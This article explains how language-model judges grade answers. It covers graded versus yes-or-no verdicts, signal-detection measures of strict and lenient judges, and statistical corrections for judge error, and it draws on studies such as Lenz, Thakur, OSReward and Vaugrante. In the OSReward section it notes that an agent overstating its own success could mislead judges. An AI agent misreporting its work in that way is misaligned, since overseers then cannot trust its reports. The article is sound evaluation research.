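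The Lenz figures give the share of claims that each model placed in each category, so we can calculate how many it would accept under different two-way rules. Nobody asked the models for two-way verdicts, though, and they might have drawn the line elsewhere if asked.

| Verdicts that count as accurate | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Sonar | Grok | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only | 51% | 41% | 60% | 32% | 59% | 28 points |
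| True and Mostly True | 71% | 67% | 67% | 60% | 73% | 13 points |
| True, Mostly True and Mixed | 78% | 72% | 71% | 72% | 76% | 7 points |
| Everything except False | 87% | 86% | 77% | 89% | 82% | 12 points |

The models accept between 32% and 60% of the claims if only True counts as accurate, and between 60% and 73% if Mostly True counts as well. These figures may be off by about a point because the study's published percentages are rounded.

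Each gap in the last column is also the minimum disagreement between the two models. Under the strictest rule, at least 28% of all claims are ones that Gemini accepts and Sonar does not rate True. The actual disagreement could be larger. Under the second rule, for example, GPT and Gemini each accept 67% of claims, but these may not be the same claims.

The rule also changes how the models rank. Gemini accepts the most claims under the first rule and the fewest under the last, while Sonar does the reverse, because Gemini put only 16% of claims in the three middle categories, compared with 56% for Sonar. Counting Mostly True as accurate therefore adds 28 points to Sonar's acceptance rate but only 7 to Gemini's. Calling either model strict or lenient would be misleading without saying which rule applies.

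### When both verdicts are defensible

Jordanov and colleagues argue that only one of the five verdicts on a claim can be most nearly correct, so at least one model must be wrong on 63% of the claims. They acknowledge that some claims might reasonably fit more than one category, which weakens the argument. If a claim falls on the boundary between True and Mostly True, two models can choose different labels without either being wrong.

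*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how the usual way of testing judges is affected when more than one label is reasonable. Researchers normally have several people label each item, combine their labels into a single "correct" one, and measure how often the judge matches it. Each person has to choose one label, a format known as forced choice. Raters could instead mark every label they consider reasonable ("accurate", "inaccurate" or both), which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set.

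Forced choice hides the difference between a real dispute and shared uncertainty. Suppose 100 people grade the answer "July 1969", and 60 call it accurate while 40 call it inaccurate. They might all be sure of their verdicts, or they might all think either verdict would be fine and have picked one only because they had to. The forced-choice results would be the same in both cases, but response sets would show the difference.

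Forcing a choice can also make the worse judge look better. Suppose that of 100 answers, 70 are clearly accurate, 10 are clearly inaccurate and 20 could go either way. When people have to choose, they accept the 20. Judge A sorts all 100 answers into the same three groups as the people do, but rejects the 20 when it has to choose. Judge B accepts the 20, but also accepts 5 of the 10 clearly inaccurate answers. Judge B agrees with the people on 95 answers and judge A on only 80, so a forced-choice test would favour B. With response sets, A would match the people on all 100.

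Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 existing rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as judges. They used each approach to select a judge and measured how well that judge performed. In the worst case across the experiments, the judge selected by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, includes a case study on toxic online comments. The original dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one label, so the researchers didn't know how many of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". They tried assumptions ranging from 0% to 40%. They flagged a comment if at least half of all raters would have considered "toxic" a reasonable label, and measured how often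 each judge led to the same decision.

Which judge was best depended heavily on that unknown number, although forced-choice agreement always favoured Claude Sonnet 3.5. If nobody in the combined group would have accepted "toxic", Sonnet led to the same decision as the human ratings on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. If 40% would have accepted it, Sonnet's figure fell to 42% and Mistral Small's rose to 100%. Mistral Small's results are what one would expect from a judge that flags nearly everything, which is almost always wrong when few comments count as toxic and always right when they all do. Even so, the case shows that forced-choice labels can be consistent with very different rankings of the same judges.

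A reasonable objection to using response sets is that if an evaluator plans to use a judge's two-way verdicts, how the judge handles the 20 unclear answers is part of its performance, and judge A's tendency to reject them has consequences. Guerdan and colleagues measure performance against the response sets, so the 31% figure depends on accepting those as the right standard. Still, B's mistakes are more serious than A's disagreements, which are all about unclear answers. It seems better to know this, because a clearer rubric might fix A's disagreements.

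The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues propose is to add a third option, such as "maybe", with a clear instruction to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. In their simulations, one human rating per item with this option worked as well for selecting a judge as three ratings per item without it.

### Partial credit

"Maybe" means that either verdict would be reasonable, whereas a rater who gives partial credit can be sure that the answer is partly right. For example, an answer that names only three of the five Tudor monarchs is clearly incomplete, whether or not incomplete lists count as accurate under the rubric.

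*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges, using a scale that allowed partial credit. The test contained 1,994 responses from systems that answer questions using documents. Each response came with a reference answer and scores from three trained human annotators. A response scored 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it covered only part of it, and 0 if it failed to answer or conflicted with the facts.

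This settles some of the cases that a two-way verdict leaves open. "July 1969" and the incomplete list of monarchs would presumably both score 0.5. The scale handles false additions less well than missing information. "20 July 1969, on Apollo 12" is still a problem because it fully answers the question but also contains a factual error.

A score of 0.5 for partial answers is also coarse, because a list of four monarchs gets the same score as a list of one. And someone now has to set two cutoffs instead of one, deciding both what counts as a full answer and how little an answer can contain before it scores 0.

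The human annotators agreed fairly well on these scores, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.80. But Han and colleagues had no two-way labels for comparison, so we can't tell whether the middle score raised or lowered agreement. The annotators had also studied worked examples and completed a pilot of 350 tasks, which may have led them to a common standard.

The judges used a slightly different scale from the humans. Each judge graded a response twice, with the order of the reference answer and the response swapped the second time, and the final score was the average of the two grades. Grades of 1 and 0.5 would average to 0.75, which no human annotator could give. Averaging reduces the effect of the order, but it also hides that the judge's two grades differed.

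Four of the judges agreed with the humans slightly more than the humans agreed with one another. Their average kappas with the humans were between 0.804 and 0.813, compared with 0.801 between humans. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and suggest that they may be filtering out individual human errors or may be ignoring subtleties about which people reasonably disagree. The difference is too small to be strong evidence for either explanation.

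Averaging partial credit also loses information. On this scale, system A from the earlier example always gives the right month and year, so it averages 0.5. System B gives the full date half the time and a wrong year the other half, so it also averages 0.5. Someone choosing between them would need to know how many answers received each score.

### The case for two labels

A two-way verdict has advantages. Many uses of a judge require a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to show an answer to a user or count it as correct on a benchmark. If the judge returns "mostly accurate", someone still has to decide what to do with the answer. Two labels also have only one boundary for judges to disagree about, while a five-point scale has four, and a judge may not be able to tell all five points apart reliably.

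Some evidence supports that last concern. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges that rated the overall quality of single responses without a reference answer. Each judge rated the same response ten times, with the model's randomness set fairly high. At least one rating in five differed from the score that the judge gave most often. If a judge's score can easily change from 7 to 8 on the next run, the difference between 7 and 8 doesn't mean much. The judges also gave many responses the same score, so the scale distinguished poorly between them.

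However, these ratings were of general quality, which is less clearly defined than accuracy. A one-step change on a long scale also matters less than a change in a two-way verdict, which moves an answer from full marks to none. A fair comparison would measure the error each scale causes in the final score instead of counting changed ratings.

Human fact-checkers also have trouble with the middle of the scale. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared ratings from PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements that both had examined. The two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the ambiguous range, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

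Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-Checking" Fact Checkers*, found much better agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes. Of 749 claims that both had checked, only one had conflicting verdicts after the researchers adjusted for minor rating differences. The conflict with Lim is smaller than it seems, because the adjustment removes the kind of small differences that are common in the middle of a scale. Snopes also checks many viral rumours, which may be easier to judge than politicians' statements.

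Jordanov and colleagues mention another measure of human agreement, a kappa of 0.619 between annotators of AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. Comparing it with the five models' alpha of 0.77 doesn't show whether the models agree more than people do, because AVeriTeC uses different claims and labels, and the models' alpha gives partial credit for near misses.

A two-way verdict reduces disagreement only if few answers fall close to the line between its two labels. The human results partly support using two labels, because merging labels will remove many disagreements if most are between neighbouring labels. In the Lenz study, a claim that some models called True and the others called Mostly True would no longer count as a disagreement if both verdicts meant "accurate". But if only True meant "accurate", the same small difference would become a complete disagreement, and the models'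 acceptance rates would differ by as much as 28 points.

An evaluator who needs a yes or a no can ask the judge for a finer label, then decide which labels count as a yes. This makes the rule visible and lets other people check whether a different cutoff would change which system scores higher. No one can recover the finer labels from two-way verdicts alone. The main uncertainty is whether a judge that calls an answer "mostly accurate" on a longer scale would call it "accurate" if the only other choice were "inaccurate". The Lenz study can't be used to check this, because each model graded each claim on only one scale.

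## Strict and lenient judges, and what they do to a reported score

If one judge accepts 60% of a set of answers and another accepts 32%, the first may be worse at spotting errors, or it may spot the same errors and tolerate more of them. The acceptance rates alone can't show which. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations if we know which answers are accurate. Researchers developed it in the 1950s to study how well observers such as radar operators detect faint signals. Stanislaw and Todorov write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that it may apply to any area of psychology that involves telling two types of stimulus apart.

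### Evidence and threshold

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some evidence that it is accurate, and treats the strength of that evidence as a single number. Accurate answers usually give stronger evidence than inaccurate ones, but the two groups overlap, because a plausible mistake can look better than a badly worded accurate answer. The judge accepts every answer whose evidence is above its threshold and rejects the rest. *Theory of Signal Detectability*, a course handout from Appalachian State University, calls this the most reasonable and consistent way to decide.

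Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but two rates are enough to estimate both the judge's ability and its threshold. H is the share of accurate answers that the judge accepts, which is its sensitivity. F is the share of inaccurate answers that it accepts, or 1 minus its specificity. If the evidence follows a bell curve in each group, and both curves have the same spread, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

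c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It measures the judge's ability to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and is 0 if the judge can't tell them apart. The second measure, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

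### Two judges with the same ability

Imagine two judges. Judge A accepts 95% of accurate answers and 36% of inaccurate ones, while judge B accepts 64% and 5%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| z(H) | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| z(F) | −0.36 | −1.64 |
| d′ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| c | −0.64 | 0.64 |

The judges are equally able, but A is lenient and B is strict. Suppose they grade the same 1,000 answers, half of which are accurate, and both have the same evidence about each answer. Since only their thresholds differ, A accepts every answer that B accepts, plus 310 others.

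| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 320 | 25 |
| Only A accepts | 155 | 155 |
| Both reject | 25 | 320 |

Each judge grades 795 of the 1,000 answers correctly, or 79.5%. (For balanced sets, a University of Birmingham handout gives a shortcut for calculating this share, 0.5 + (H − F)/2.) Yet A reports that 65.5% of the answers are accurate, and B reports 34.5%. They disagree on 31% of the answers, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.43.

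The judges would rank all 1,000 answers in the same order, but someone who saw only that kappa might conclude that they viewed the answers quite differently. Siding with one judge wouldn't help, because each is right about half of the disputed answers. If the judges also made independent mistakes in reading the answers, their disagreement would rise to about 37% of answers and kappa would fall to 0.32.

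Both thresholds also make the judges less accurate than they could be. A judge with the same d′ but a threshold at the midpoint would classify about 84% of these answers correctly and report the true figure of 50%.

These calculations assume that the two bell curves have the same spread, which may not be true of language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three models told correct answers from incorrect ones over 168,000 trials, and found unequal spreads in all three. With unequal spreads, d′ changes when the threshold moves. The study measured the inequality as a slope, which would be 1 if the spreads were equal and was between 0.52 and 0.84 for these models. If judge A had a slope of 0.6 and became strict enough to accept only 5% of inaccurate answers, its d′ would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 even though its ability hadn't changed. A small difference in d′ between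 a strict judge and a lenient one is therefore weak evidence that their abilities differ.

The same idea works for longer scales. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) had 17 open-weight models rate news summaries from 1 to 5, then fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's severity separately from summary quality.

### From true accuracy to reported score

Let θ be the true share of accurate answers. The judge accepts some of the accurate answers and some of the inaccurate ones, so the share it reports as accurate is:

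p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For judge A, this is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 65.5%, and for judge B it is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 34.5%. The results depend on which system the judges are grading.

| True accuracy | A reports | B reports | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.9% | 10.9% | 67.1% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 34.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 58.1% | 91.9% | 67.1% |

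The two reports are always 31 points apart, but A's is nearly correct for a very good system and B's for a very bad one. Lee and colleagues show that every imperfect judge that does better than chance overstates the accuracy of systems below some break-even point and understates it for systems above that point. The break-even point is about 88% for A and 12% for B. Even a lenient judge can therefore make a system look worse than it is, as A would by reporting 92% for a system that was right 95% of the time.

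A judge's errors distort comparisons between systems much less than they distort individual scores. Suppose one system is right 60% of the time and another 70%. Judge A reports 71.4% and 77.3%, and judge B reports 40.4% and 46.3%. Both judges rank the systems correctly but shrink the 10-point difference to 5.9 points. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge always multiplies a true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.59 for both A and B.

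Real judges can also rank systems well while scoring them badly. Thakur and colleagues had judges grade quiz answers from nine models. One judge, Mistral 7B, agreed only moderately with humans on individual answers, but it ranked the models almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A crude program that checked whether the response contained a reference answer ranked the models just as well, with a correlation of 0.99.

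Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J rather than by the share of verdicts they get right, because that share depends on the mix of answers. In one example, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained one. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second was right more often (90% of the time, against 85%), mainly because violations were rare, but its J was lower, at 0.49 compared with 0.61 for the first.

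Even J depends on a judge's threshold as well as its ability. These judges have similar d′ values, about 1.7 and 1.6. If the equal-spread model holds, moving the second judge's threshold to the midpoint would raise its J to about 0.57 and remove most of the difference in J.

### Leniency in the judges of 2024

Thakur and colleagues used a simpler model to estimate how lenient their judges were. They assumed that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c. The rest of the time, it calls the answer correct with probability P_+, whatever the answer is. They call P_+ the judge's leniency bias. On these assumptions, the reported score is a weighted average of the true accuracy and the leniency bias:

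p = P_c × θ + (1 − P_c) × P_+

In this model P_c equals J, and P_+ is the break-even point. Judges A and B both have a P_c of 0.59, but P_+ is 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B.

The table shows the estimates for six of the judges. The last column gives the score each judge would report, according to the formula, if half of the answers were correct.

| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Report when 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
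| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 61% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 67% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 40% |

Seven of the eight judges with published estimates had a P_+ above 0.5. The exception was JudgeLM 7B, which was trained specifically for judging. JudgeLM 7B and Llama 2 70B are real examples of judges B and A, because they have almost the same P_c but would report scores 27 points apart. A high P_+ has little effect on the score if the judge is rarely wrong, so Llama 3 70B would overstate it by only 5 points.

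Much of the leniency came from accepting incomplete answers. Thakur and colleagues labelled the types of error in 900 answers from one of the weaker models, then checked how often the two best judges caught each type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the underspecified ones. Llama 3 70B rejected 97% and 23%, respectively.

The study also found that the judges that agreed best with humans tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances, which seems to conflict with this leniency. Both can be true if most of the answers were correct, since a judge then has few chances to accept a wrong one. But in this model, false rejections outnumber false acceptances only when true accuracy is above P_+, which is 69% for GPT-4 Turbo and 90% for Llama 3 70B. Accuracy above 69% is easy to believe, but accuracy above 90% is harder to believe.

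These models are now several generations old, but later studies of factual grading have also found strict judges. In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, which give a c of about 0.4. It would have marked 62% of the answers accurate when humans accepted 72%.

### Strict and lenient judges of computer tasks

The largest recent comparison of strictness covers computer tasks rather than factual answers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate a computer or phone. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The test set contained 1,019 runs, 43% of them successful. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements among them.

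The study plots the share of successes each judge accepted against the share of failures it caught. Judges on the diagonal are equally good at both. Most judges fell on the lenient side, and a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, on the strict side. The last column below combines the published rates with the true share of successes.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Verdicts correct | Success rate it would report |
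|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 69.4% | 74% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are right about equally often, but their reported success rates would be 14 points apart. Gemini may even be the abler judge, with a d′ of 2.3 against Haiku's 2.0, and lose on accuracy because its threshold is too low. (The formula is unreliable for very extreme judges. It gives Qwen3-VL-30B a d′ of 2.8, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 2.6, because Qwen accepted nearly every success. It also accepted more than half of the failures.)

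In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task. Thakur's judges had similar trouble with underspecified answers, but the cause may be different. Sun and colleagues found that the judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judges saw moved it by less than half a point. An agent that confidently claimed success could therefore mislead them. A judge comparing a date with a reference answer sees much less of this kind of text, so the results don't show that the same models would be lenient about facts.

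### Recovering the true score

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the reported score also works backwards. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing by J gives the true accuracy:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected score is (0.655 + 0.64 − 1) / 0.59 for judge A and (0.345 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.59 for judge B. Both equal 0.295 / 0.59, or 50%, so the correction removes the whole 31-point difference between the judges.

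Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. Nobody knows a judge's exact error rates, so they estimate the rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers labeled by people.

The corrected score then has several sources of uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues combine in one confidence interval. Leaving out some small adjustments, the 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of:

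[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, q₁ is the sensitivity, and q₀ is the specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ accurate answers and m₀ inaccurate ones. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty from grading only a sample of the system's answers. The second comes from estimating the specificity and matters most when many answers are inaccurate. The third comes from estimating the sensitivity and matters most when many are accurate. Dividing by J² makes the interval wider for a poor judge.

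Suppose judge A has graded 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate answers for calibration. An ordinary confidence interval for A's raw score is 65.5% plus or minus 2.9 points, which looks precise but excludes the true score. The corrected score is 50% plus or minus 10.1 points. Having A grade more answers would barely narrow this interval, because the calibration set alone contributes plus or minus 8.8 points. The published formula also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each estimate, which makes it more reliable for small samples. With this adjustment, the interval is about 39% to 60%.

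Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and whose specificity was 0.7. Across 10,000 repetitions, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy they tried. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the break-even point.

They also propose labelling more inaccurate answers than accurate ones for calibration, because Judge A makes most of its mistakes on inaccurate answers. Under their rule, the split would be 117 inaccurate answers and 83 accurate ones, which narrows the interval from ±10.1 points to ±9.7. But this split is hard to arrange in advance, because nobody knows which answers are inaccurate before labelling them.

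### The price of labelled answers

An evaluator who can collect 200 human labels could also do without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and counted the accurate ones, the result would be 50% plus or minus 6.9 points, a smaller margin of error than the corrected judge's 10.1 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the correction can beat a simple count, even with unlimited judge verdicts. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbot responses, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks measure preferences, so the results don't show how many judges would be good enough for factual answers.

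Another method makes better use of the labels if they come from the system under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the share of accurate answers in the labelled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge accepts a larger or smaller share of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so with a useless judge the estimate depends only on the human labels. With labels for 200 randomly chosen answers and judge A's verdicts on 1,000 others, PPI++ would give an interval of about ±5.7 points. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan and Gladen's formula.

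The older formula has the advantage that it still works when the labelled calibration set has a different share of accurate answers from the test set, because it uses only the judge's error rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, confirmed this in its own comparison. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average. The competing method was off by 14 points when 30% of the calibration answers were accurate, and by 14 points in the other direction when 70% were.

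### When the error rates change

Reusing a calibration set saves labels, but the correction is accurate only if the judge's error rates are the same on every system. Suppose judge A accepts 36% of inaccurate answers in the calibration set, but a new system's mistakes are more convincing, and A accepts 50% of them. If the new system is right half of the time, A's raw score for it is 72.5%. Correcting that score with the old 36% rate gives 62%, when the true accuracy is 50%. The higher error rate added 7 points to the raw score, and dividing by J increased that error to 12 points.

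Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted about 2% of answers that named the wrong thing and 66% of underspecified ones. Its overall specificity would therefore be much higher for a system whose errors are mostly wrong guesses than for one whose errors are mostly underspecified answers.

Fiedler found a case where the correction made a comparison worse. It compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

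| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

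The raw verdicts ranked the worse model higher, and correcting them with shared error rates widened its lead. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the better model higher but exaggerated its lead.

Fiedler suggests estimating J for each model and not sharing error rates if the values clearly differ. This check would have caught the problem in biology but not in maths, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind in maths by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The check also requires labelled answers from every model, which removes much of the saving from reusing a calibration set.

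Harder cases can change the error rates even more. Sun and colleagues made a subset of 284 difficult runs, mostly ones that had divided their human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 74% of failures in the full set but only 31% in the difficult one. Its verdicts on the difficult runs would give a success rate of 76%, or 72% after correction with its error rates from the full set, but the true rate is 30%. This is an extreme example because the researchers chose these runs for being hard to judge, but a set of borderline answers would be hard to judge for similar reasons.

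### When there is no agreed label

The correction also requires a true label for every answer in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements. If graders disagree about an answer like "July 1969", that rule determines whether a judge that accepts it has made a mistake.

Suppose a set contains 400 clearly accurate answers, 400 clearly inaccurate ones and 200 borderline ones. Two judges grade all the clear answers correctly, but the lenient judge accepts the borderline answers and the strict judge rejects them. Their raw scores are 60% and 40%. If the human labellers accept borderline answers, the strict judge's sensitivity is 0.67, and the correction raises its score to 60%. If the labellers reject them, the lenient judge's specificity is 0.67, and the correction lowers its score to 40%. The corrected scores agree in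 both cases, but only because the correction has replaced the judges' thresholds with the labellers'.

The choice of labels can matter more than the choice of judge. In the toxic-comment case study by Guerdan and colleagues, the judges' errors depended on what share of the raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would have accepted that label. The smallest error by any judge in estimating the share of toxic comments was 37 points if none of those raters would have accepted it, but 1 point if 40% would have.

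## How the choice of model and prompt moves the threshold

Evaluators rarely set a judge's threshold on purpose, but their choice of model, prompt and any rule for combining verdicts makes the judge stricter or more lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured the effect of the model and the prompt by having 60 judges grade the same answers.

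### Sixty judges and 600 answers

The 600 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions on many subjects. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions and any that needed an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers to be judged. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the reference answer, and returned one of two verdicts. Combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort (low and medium) produced 60 judges.

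All 60 judges agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. The researchers used the majority verdict as the correct label for these 553 answers, and labelled the other 47, which they called ambiguous, by hand. The judges matched these labels 96.5% of the time on average, and even the worst judge matched them 92.7% of the time.

The models differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. The table's counts of false acceptances and false rejections are calculated from the published error totals and percentages. Six judges used each model, so each model gave 3,600 verdicts.

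| Model | False acceptances | False rejections | Share of errors that are false acceptances | Effect on reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 208 | 6 | 97.2% | +5.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 16 | 86.8% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 105 | 28 | 78.9% | +2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 71 | 21 | 77.2% | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 33 | 69.4% | +1.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 66 | 39 | 62.9% | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 55 | 58.6% | +0.6 |
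| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 72 | 44.2% | −0.4 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 32 | 42 | 43.2% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 93 | 41.1% | −0.8 |

The last column is the difference between the two counts divided by 3,600, since a false acceptance raises the reported score and a false rejection lowers it. The share of false acceptances, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, varies by 56 points between models, but the reported score varies by only 6.4. Without Gemini 3.7 Flash, the score varies by 3.3 points. (Gemini may have been lenient partly because a related model wrote the answers.)

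The prompt also changed the balance of errors. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction. The middle one added more detailed instructions and four examples, and the longest added grading rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

| Prompt | False acceptances | False rejections | Share of errors that are false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Middle | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
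| Longest | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Across 12,000 verdicts per row, judges with the longest prompt were clearly stricter than those with the shortest, but the share of answers they accepted was only about 1.9 points lower.

### What a share of errors can hide

A judge's share of false acceptances depends on how many of the answers are inaccurate as well as on the judge's threshold. All 60 judges graded the same answers, so this doesn't affect comparisons between them, but a share above 50% doesn't prove that a judge is lenient. Converting the counts into sensitivity and specificity, and then into d′ and c, would require knowing how many of the 600 answers are accurate.

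The share can also change when the judge's tolerance for inaccurate answers doesn't, or stay the same when it does. These are the counts for four of the models with the shortest and longest prompts:

| Model | False acceptances, shortest → longest | False rejections, shortest → longest | Share that are false acceptances, shortest → longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 → 18 | 7 → 18 | 81.6% → 50.0% |
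| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 | 71.0% → 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 | 82.6% → 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 | 97.4% → 96.8% |

GPT-5.5 behaved like a judge with a stricter threshold, accepting fewer inaccurate answers and rejecting accurate ones more often. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro also rejected accurate answers more often, but they accepted as many inaccurate ones as before, or slightly more, so accepted inaccurate answers fell steeply as a share of their mistakes. Gemini accepted 13 fewer inaccurate answers, but its share barely moved because it almost never rejected an accurate one.

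GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek account for 97 of the 150 false rejections that the longest prompt added. Across the other eight models, false acceptances fell from 289 to 205 and false rejections rose from 63 to 116, which looks more like an ordinary shift in threshold.

Some of the study's most striking percentages are based on very few errors. On the 124 answers with near agreement, the share of a model's errors that were false acceptances ranged from 0% for three of the models to 100% for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Terra's 0% is based on 57 errors, but GPT-5.5's is based on 5. Kimi K3's share was 50% with medium reasoning and 0% with low, with two errors at each setting. The errors also aren't independent, because six judges based on the same model can all make the same mistake about the same answer.

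### A longer prompt with a different standard

The longest prompt explained the task in more detail and also gave rules for grading. The judge had to compare the final answer with the reference and, if they matched, check that the reasoning was sound. One critical error made the whole response incorrect, even if the final answer looked plausible, and so did a missing part of a multi-part answer.

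The reasoning check can only make a judge stricter, because it applies only to answers that pass the comparison with the reference. Another rule, which accepts equivalent forms of an answer, could make the judge more lenient. An answer that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out could pass with the shortest prompt and fail with the longest, and both verdicts would follow the instructions. The experiment therefore can't show whether length alone makes judges stricter. Testing this would require a long prompt with the same standard as the short one.

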